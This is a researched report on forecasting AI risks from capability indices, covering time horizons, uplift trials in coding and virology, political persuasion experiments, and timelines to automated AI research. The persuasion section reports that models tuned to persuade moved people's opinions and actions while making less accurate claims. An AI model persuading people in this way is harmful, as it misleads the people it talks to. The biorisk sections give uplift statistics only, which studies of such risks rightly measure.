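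Suppose each model answers 60% of the questions correctly. Astra would answer 59% of the remaining 40% wrongly, which is 24% of all questions, while Carbon would answer only 4% of all questions wrongly. When Astra gave an answer, it would be right 72% of the time, compared with 93% for Carbon.

The Intelligence Index includes this trait but gives it only 5% of the weight, so the 48-point gap between the two models is worth 2.4 index points. A model could make up for it by scoring 16 points higher on the FrontierCode programming test, but someone who needs a medical fact would probably not accept that exchange.

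Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested more generally which safety measures correlate with capability. They ran dozens of models on standard capability benchmarks, used the first principal component of the results as each model's capability score, and correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the correlations were high. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. Results on measures of social bias and of resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards did not reliably improve with capability. More capable models also scored higher on a test of hazardous knowledge, where a lower score is safer.

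Whether models' stated confidence improved with capability depended on the formula used to score it. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the model's stated confidence, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24. One that is right 90% of the time and always states 99% confidence has a better score, 0.10, even though it is overconfident and the first model is not. Brier scores improved closely in line with capability, but calibration error, which measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, did not. A chart of falling Brier scores could therefore suggest that models are becoming better calibrated when they are only becoming more accurate.

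Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, and they want safety researchers to concentrate on measures that don't simply follow capability. That is a reasonable rule for deciding what to credit as safety progress, but a property can be important for safety and still improve with capability. LMCA is a later example, since good judgement about arguments would help with safety research and seems to improve as models become more capable. A high correlation between the index and such a property is useful to forecasters because the index helps them predict the property, at least when comparing weak models with strong ones.

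### Profiles instead of a single number

Some organisations rate each skill separately. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI from level 1 to level 5, where 5 is roughly human performance. They cover nine abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. In the first edition, which covered systems from late 2024, AI scored no higher than level 3 on any ability.

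The indicators show that AI can be better at language than at handling objects, a difference an average would hide. They are much less useful for forecasting. Each level covers a wide range of performance, so an ability can improve for years while its rating stays the same. There is also no equation for converting a level into a success rate on a new task.

ADeLe, a more precise method, describes the demands of individual questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for demands such as reasoning, attention and specialist knowledge. An AI model used written rules to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. The researchers then tested 15 language models and plotted each one's success rate against the level of each demand. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level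 at which it succeeds half the time, so its profile is 18 numbers in the same units as the question ratings.

ADeLe predicts whether a model will answer a new question correctly by rating the question's demands. A statistical program trained on the model's earlier successes and failures then uses those ratings to estimate its chance of success. These predictions were better than those of programs that worked directly from the question's text, especially for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. This is good evidence that demand scales are useful for new questions. It doesn't show that 18 abilities predict success better than one, because the competing programs didn't use a capability index. The questions also had answers that were easy to check, so the result may not extend to long projects or tasks that require judgement.

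*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* provides a more direct comparison. It extends the ECI to four abilities, and it predicted held-out scores better than a single-ability version. The single-ability version also relied on its makers leaving out benchmarks that people find easy, such as ARC-AGI. ADeLe avoids some of the instability in the four-ability estimates by using thousands of individual questions instead of a few benchmark averages.

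Profiles are also harder to extrapolate than an index. ADeLe can estimate how an existing model will do on a task that nobody has tried, but a forecast for next year's models would need a trend for every ability the task requires, each based on less data than the index trend. If a task depends mostly on skills that have improved together, the index trend may well give the better forecast. For a task that depends on a skill that has improved more slowly, such as judgement, the forecaster needs that skill's own trend, even if it is noisy.

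## Trials of what people achieve with AI help

Several risks that worry governments depend on what people can do with an AI model's help. A model that answers virology questions perfectly adds little danger if its user can't carry out the advice, or could have found the same answers with a search engine. To forecast such a risk, we need to know how often people succeed with AI and how often they succeed without it. Researchers call the difference between these two rates uplift, and a benchmark provides neither rate.

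An uplift trial estimates both numbers. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give both groups the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or have easier tasks than people who don't.

Trials need many participants to detect a modest effect. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without AI and 15% succeed with it. If a trial has 75 people in each group, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 75) = 4.9 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends almost 10 points in each direction. The trial would probably miss the 5-point difference, even though AI had increased the number of successes by half.

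### Experienced developers in 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

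Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the 19% figure adjusts for the fact that the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, by the developers' own estimates. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of almost 40%.

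METR's time horizon would not have settled the question in advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and on METR's average slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. A two-hour task is one doubling above the horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1.8), or about 35%. But METR measures task length by how long the task takes people who are new to a project. If a newcomer would need eight hours for a task that takes the project's own developers two, the chance falls to about 14%.

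Suppose a developer spends 30 minutes prompting the AI and checking its work, then does the whole two-hour task by hand if the AI has failed. The expected time is 30 + (1 − p) × 120 minutes, where p is the AI's chance of success. With p = 35% that is 108 minutes, 10% less than without the AI. With p = 14% it is 133 minutes, 11% more. The same horizon is therefore compatible with AI speeding these developers up or slowing them down. Still, few forecasters would have predicted a slowdown, because the developers were free to ignore the AI whenever it didn't help. They seem to have kept using it because they thought it was saving them time.

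Becker and colleagues found evidence for several other causes. The developers knew their code very well and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and their projects averaged over a million lines. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Much of that code would pass automatic tests, but the project's maintainers would send it back.

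### Why the next estimate was hard to read

METR began a second study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, warn that its results are an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. The estimates that METR (2026) gives are:

| | Developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
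|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Meanwhile, the longest time horizon on METR's original suite rose almost fivefold, to 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Among the returning developers, the ratio of task time with AI to task time without it fell 31%, from 1.19 to 0.82. Both measures moved in the direction a forecaster using an index would have expected, but working time changed much less than the time horizon, and neither of the late-2025 confidence intervals rules out zero effect.

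The true benefit was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 60 tasks and 40% on another 40, all of equal length. The average saving is 19%. If developers keep 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the remaining 70 tasks show an average saving of only (60 × 5 + 10 × 40) / 70 = 10%.

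Some developers also had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to account for the missing tasks and developers. Under assumptions that deliberately favour AI, it estimates a 20% speed-up, compared with about 6% in METR's overall data. The 20% gives some idea of how far selection could have moved the result, but the author doesn't offer it as a best guess.

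### Software since then

METR has since tried cheaper kinds of evidence. In one study, METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long seven of its staff would have needed without AI for the work in 5,305 transcripts from January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The study's author treats these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower. In a survey, METR (2026) asked people separately about their speed and the value of what they produced, but warned that respondents struggle to answer such questions accurately. The 2025 trial supports that warning, since its participants got even the direction of the effect wrong.

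A newer design lets every participant use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone used AI, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. It also used a single, easily scored task, so the speed-up may not apply to messier work.

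Faster coding doesn't raise a company's output by the same amount. If programmers spend 40% of their time writing code, doubling their coding speed saves 20% of their total time, and even instant coding would save only 40%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain carried through to the companies' software output. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

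Researchers can't easily randomise a whole AI laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on internal data and interviews instead, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI assistance. Without a comparison group, that share is much harder to check than a trial result.

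The evidence has moved a long way from a 19% slowdown, so quoting that figure as a description of AI in late 2026 would be a mistake. An index would have helped a forecaster expect the change but would have helped little in estimating its size, because nobody has a stable rate for converting index points or hours of time horizon into hours saved.

### Written tests of biology

The gap between tests and trials is wider in biology. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of practical questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the organisers of a later laboratory trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer's account of a new model, describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the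 ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

Access to models also greatly improves beginners' scores on such tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The largest gain was on a similar test about human pathogens, where novices with AI models scored about four times as high as novices with only the internet. The study reports that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate across the benchmarks (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from roughly 5% to 17%, about a 3.4-fold increase.

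The study was not fully randomised, because the ten participants who did most of the written tests alternated between working with and without AI. Still, this does not easily explain such a large effect. On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so people were failing to use some of the models' ability even in written tests, before any laboratory work.

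### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks related to producing a virus. All of them had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had leading AI models with some of their safeguards switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

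| | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all tasks pooled | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result shows no benefit from AI, but the interval is wide enough to include a large benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase that large. They had planned for 19% of the internet group to succeed. The pooled estimate uses more of the data and suggests a modest benefit, though they chose that analysis after seeing the results. People with AI also tended to get further through each task,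 even when they didn't finish it.

Neither a general index nor the VCT would have predicted the laboratory result. The models in the trial were among the best in the world, and experts and superforecasters had expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. An index could have predicted the written results fairly well, since scores in different fields tend to rise together. But an index measures only the model, and the laboratory result also depended on the people using it.

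The gap has several plausible explanations. Experts write the VCT's questions, and they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, while novices often can't do either. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. And 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, although doing so might have helped the model spot mistakes. But more use of AI didn't clearly lead to more success, so extra practice with the tools might not have been enough.

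*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notes and conversations, weakens the argument that hands-on skill is the barrier and that better models won't change much. One task began with a planning step on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as getting that step right, and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. The new analysis found that just 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of 29 is 41%, so manual skill was probably less of an obstacle than it had seemed, and the models' wrong advice was more of one.

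Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. If so, the trial is a reasonable measure of how mid-2025 models helped novices, but it offers little reassurance about current models. Its results were becoming outdated even as it ran, since GPT-5 came out more than halfway through and METR counts four new frontier models launched during the trial.

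The post on METR's site proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, and using benchmarks for each new model in between. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than cost. The trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, but its cost of $1.9 million was less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions.

The trial also provides little evidence about other kinds of user, because its participants worked alone, had materials and equipment provided, and were not experts. The benefit can also vary between models of the same generation. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a controlled trial with an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

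### Political persuasion

Persuasion trials measure changes in people's opinions, so researchers can run them quickly and with far more people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

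The researchers varied the size of the models, their post-training (the training that follows learning to predict text) and their instructions.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| The same, among models with identical post-training | +1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| The same, among models with their developers' own post-training | +0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |
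| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | +2.32 | |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Giving the model personal information about the user | +0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but other changes could easily outweigh size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although both were about the same size. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points, so matching that gain through scale alone would take about 160 times the compute. The March version also moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than the larger GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1).

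A general index would therefore have predicted part of the result, which is that among models differing mainly in size, the more capable ones were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with compute rather than with an index such as the ECI. The ECI might have predicted persuasion somewhat better than compute did, because it also rises when post-training improves a model's test scores. But someone who looked for dangerous persuaders only among the top-ranked models would still have missed the most worrying case. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9 when the researchers had it generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one most likely to persuade. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, which is far more capable in general.

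The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so training for persuasion could raise the risk from a model while lowering its scores on factual benchmarks, and therefore its index.

The 2025 experiments didn't compare AI directly with human campaigning, and, as *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes, they tested no models newer than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Newer studies have begun to address both gaps. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the result in its title. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14,779 British adults. It found sizable effects on what people did, such as signing a real petition with their name and email address. This matters because a shift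 on a 100-point scale doesn't always lead to action.

The conversations in the 2025 experiments lasted nine minutes on average. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. A real campaign could talk to the same person many times, which might have a larger effect than one conversation. But the researchers paid people to take part, and a campaign would first have to persuade voters to talk to its chatbot.

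## Forecasts from aggregate trends compared with outcomes

A forecaster can extend the trend in an index to predict the index's future value, a model's score on one benchmark, or an event such as the proof of a famous theorem. A forecast of the index is accurate if the trend continues. Predicting a benchmark score also requires knowing the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Predicting an event requires knowing how much capability it takes, and no index contains that information. So far, forecasts of the index have been much more accurate than forecasts of benchmarks or events.

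### The index

Ho and colleagues tested their scale by extending the September 2024 trend by a year. The forecast was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models spread so quickly. They chose a starting date right when those models were introduced, which made the test about as hard as possible, so a slight miss is a good result. But they already knew the outcome when they ran the test, and one test gives little evidence of how often such forecasts fail.

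A forecast of about 4.4 units by October 2028 assumes growth of 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 to 16 ECI points. GPT-5, from August 2025, has an ECI of 150 by definition. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra, available by September 2026, an ECI of 166. That is a gain of 16 points in about 13 months, almost exactly on the trend. Epoch AI's highest score since then is 173, which works out to about 17 points a year, slightly above the trend. Epoch's change of method in November may have affected the last few points.

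The same forecast is harder to check in working time, because the 17 weeks that Ho and colleagues derived from it could be 40-hour working weeks or 168-hour calendar weeks. Their formula gives exp(3.69 × 4.4 − 4.58) ≈ 115,000 minutes, or about 1,900 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks. Neither equals 17, but 11 is much closer. If the forecast does use calendar weeks, it is for tasks that would take one person about 71 working weeks, with a 95% interval from 11 to 126. A reader who assumed 40-hour weeks would then understate it by a factor of about four, or two doublings.

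### Cotra's time-horizon forecasts

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits her January prediction of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she chose a higher estimate because recent progress looked faster.

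By 5 March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she noted that the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

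In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. That is much closer to the January forecast of 24 hours by December 2026 than to the March revision of 100 hours, but METR had changed the task suite in between, and the pace of growth favours the revision. The January forecast required 2.3 doublings from five hours in November 2025, at almost six months each. The revision required 3.1 doublings from 12 hours in February, at about 3.6 months each, which is the doubling time METR later reported.

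With that doubling time, 12 hours in February would have become about 68 hours by November, so the 27-hour figure suggests that the new tasks give lower horizons than the old ones. Working backwards from 27 hours at the same rate gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about five hours. That is close to the 5 hours 20 minutes that METR got when it used only private tasks and corrected for errors in the human times. Cotra's March forecast probably had the growth rate about right but started from too high a horizon.

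An informal poll of about a dozen METR staff in late 2025 has the same problem. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. The result of 27 hours falls between those thresholds, but the staff were forecasting something like the old metric, and they gave only about a 60% chance that METR would still be able to report one.

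Even with an unchanged suite, these forecasts would be hard to score. If the human times were off by a factor of 2.3, an error ErnestScribbler considered, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. That range is wider than the 15 to 40 hours to which Cotra assigned 60% probability. The result also depends on which models METR tests. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no horizon estimate, and warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

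Forecasters have also expected too much progress. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have produced an 8-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, which had just been released, had a horizon of 2.3 hours. The first model above 8 hours, Opus 4.6, arrived about six months later. A forecast based on the trend alone would have been more accurate in 2025 and less accurate in early 2026.

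### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

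Over roughly the same period, the best ECI rose by about 15 points, from 158 for GPT-5.5 in the spring to 173. Under the ECI equation, a 15-point gain adds 3.15 to the log-odds of a score on a benchmark with the slope of the original ARC-AGI, 0.21. That would raise a score of 1%, which has log-odds of −4.6, to 19%. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the score would reach only 3%. For the same gain to raise a score from 1% to 70.3%, the slope would have to be at least 0.36.

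No one could have known the slope, α, in March, because every model was on the flat bottom of the curve. A model that scores 1% is ln(99)/α points below the level at which it would score 50%. At 15 points a year, closing that gap would take almost four years if α is 0.08 (57 points), a year and a half if α is 0.21 (22 points), and seven months if α is 0.5 (nine points). All three values fit scores near zero, so the index trend was compatible with what happened but wasn't enough to predict it.

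ARC-AGI-2 results would have been a better guide to ARC-AGI-3 than the aggregate trend. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. A forecast for ARC-AGI-3 would also have had to specify the setup, because the choice of setup changed the same model's score by 30 points.

### The virology milestone

Forecasts of risk often include a milestone that people expect before the harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Most participants expected that AI would first outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy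 of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 was already matching a top team in April 2025, within months of the survey.

An error of more than five years matters because participants associated the milestone with a higher risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. AI had already matched the team before the results came out.

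These were personal judgements rather than extrapolations, and an index trend might well have helped, since scores on written tests tend to rise together. It would have helped much less in forecasting the laboratory trial with novices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of that trial from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. They expected a large benefit from AI, and the trial detected none. Forecasters had therefore predicted the test result years too late, but overestimated what novices would achieve with the same generation of models. Raising every estimate of AI's effect in biology to correct the first error would have made the second one worse.

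Nobody can score the forecast of the epidemic itself any time soon, because almost every year would pass without an epidemic whether the annual risk was 0.3% or 1.5%.

### How a smooth trend produces an abrupt event

The clearest case of an abrupt outcome comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. A mathematician at Anthropic working with internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of the problems, on 20 November.

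A steady trend can produce a jump like this when an event needs only a low success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to a model and on 6 October released results on 372 of them, 63% of which were full solutions. The overall rate was 9.3%, which would be a very low score on an exam. The table below shows how many results to expect from 4,000 problems as the log-odds of success rise in equal steps.

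| Log-odds of success | Success rate | Expected results from 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| −9.2 | 0.01% | 0.4 |
| −6.9 | 0.1% | 4 |
| −4.6 | 1% | 40 |
| −2.3 | 9% | 364 |

If open problems had the same slope as ARC-AGI, each row would be 11 ECI points above the last, or about nine months of progress. The index would rise at a steady pace, but mathematicians would see no results, then a few curiosities, then a good year's worth, then hundreds at once. On a benchmark made of these problems, the scores in the first three rows would all round to 1% or less.

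Real problems differ in difficulty, which could make the jump sharper or gentler. If many famous problems are about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability makes them all solvable at about the same time. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so trying thousands of problems was affordable even though most attempts failed. Part of the abruptness also came from OpenAI releasing the results on one day.

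A model needs to succeed only once to settle a conjecture, but most jobs require reliable success. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that top the ECI. The best models are capable enough to settle famous conjectures but still fall short at ordinary office work at a research institute.

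A risk forecast depends on which of these cases the danger resembles. An attacker who can try a thousand targets and needs one success is in the same position as OpenAI with its 4,000 problems. Someone who gets a single attempt and has to get every step right needs a far more reliable model. At the same index value, the first danger could already be present while the second is years away.

### From time horizons to dates for automated research

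The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed attempt to forecast dates from horizons. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group starts from METR's horizons and their current doubling time, assumes the horizon an automated coder would need, and estimates the effective compute required to reach it, meaning training compute adjusted for better training methods. It then simulates the growth of effective compute to forecast when that level will be reached.

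In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 by April, and Eli Lifland had lowered his to 4.5, partly because METR's new task suite showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030.

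A simplified calculation shows which inputs matter most. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours in February 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a one-year horizon is log₂(2,000/1.2) = 10.7 doublings away and a three-year horizon is 12.3 away. For illustration, the last column assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Current doubling time | Horizon needed | Date with steady doublings | Date with accelerating doublings |
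|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | Autumn 2031 | Mid 2029 |
| 4 months | 3 years | Early 2030 | Mid 2028 |
| 4 months | 1 year | Late summer 2029 | Spring 2028 |

With steady doublings, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months, while cutting the required horizon to a third brings it forward by only six. Acceleration matters at least as much as either change. It also makes the required horizon almost irrelevant, because if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time is finite. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the total is 4/0.1 = 40 months, by which time the horizon would be infinite. Whether doublings accelerate is therefore the most important assumption, but it is also among the least certain, because the re-analyses of METR's data found that past results are weak evidence of whether doublings are steady or gradually accelerating.

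Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge both weaknesses. They say it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Cotra questions whether very long horizons mean anything, because few tasks are year-long in the way that fixing a simple bug is hour-long, and many large software projects may be bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that need no shared understanding might itself take two months.

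The starting point is also uncertain. Naam uses ECI scores to reconstruct an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research tasks. That implies an OpenAI estimate of about 12 minutes. The difference is about seven doublings, or 28 months if each doubling takes four months. A forecaster who thinks automating research depends on messy internal work rather than tidy test tasks should add much of that delay.

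The group's forecast dates now depend less on time horizons. In August it added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The second extrapolates the gain over normal speed, so going from 1.2 times normal speed to 1.4 counts as a doubling. These additions made the forecasts only slightly earlier.

The large change in the forecasts came in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take the assessment to mean that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. This milestone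 is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters in the group now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

The old model gave less than a 4% chance to what seems to have happened, so it is probably wrong somewhere, and the group says it could not reach strong conclusions about where. One of the group's new estimates keeps that model but discards every simulation that doesn't match the 1.7 figure, which gives a median of February 2027. For Kokotajlo's version, this means discarding more than 96% of the simulations and relying on the rest. Simpler extrapolations range from July 2027 to mid 2028. Outsiders also have little evidence for the change because Anthropic redacted material, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

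*AI 2027*, the group's older scenario, has a mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. Yet if METR's estimate is right, the speed-up from AI at Anthropic, which those measures were supposed to predict, is five months ahead of the scenario.

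One of the group's November methods uses the ECI directly and has the same difficulty. To reconcile the reported speed-up with the index, Lifland and colleagues infer that each ECI point has recently added more to research speed than earlier points did, so they have to extrapolate the effect of each point as well as the index itself. The resulting forecast is July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already speeding up research a year ago.

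## Index trends as evidence that AI progress is speeding up

Most risks depend on what AI can do at a given time, so a forecaster wants to know the level of an index. The risk that AI will speed up its own development depends on how fast AI is improving, so for that risk a forecaster looks at the slope. If AI makes researchers faster, they build better AI sooner, which makes them faster still. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that this feedback loop could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

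AI could speed up research long before it can do all the work itself. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing this possibility, and for citing a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. An index might show the speed-up early, because its slope should rise while people still do much of the work.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its precautions for more capable models, now includes a threshold for faster AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold in the July 2026 version if it observes or expects capability improvements at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

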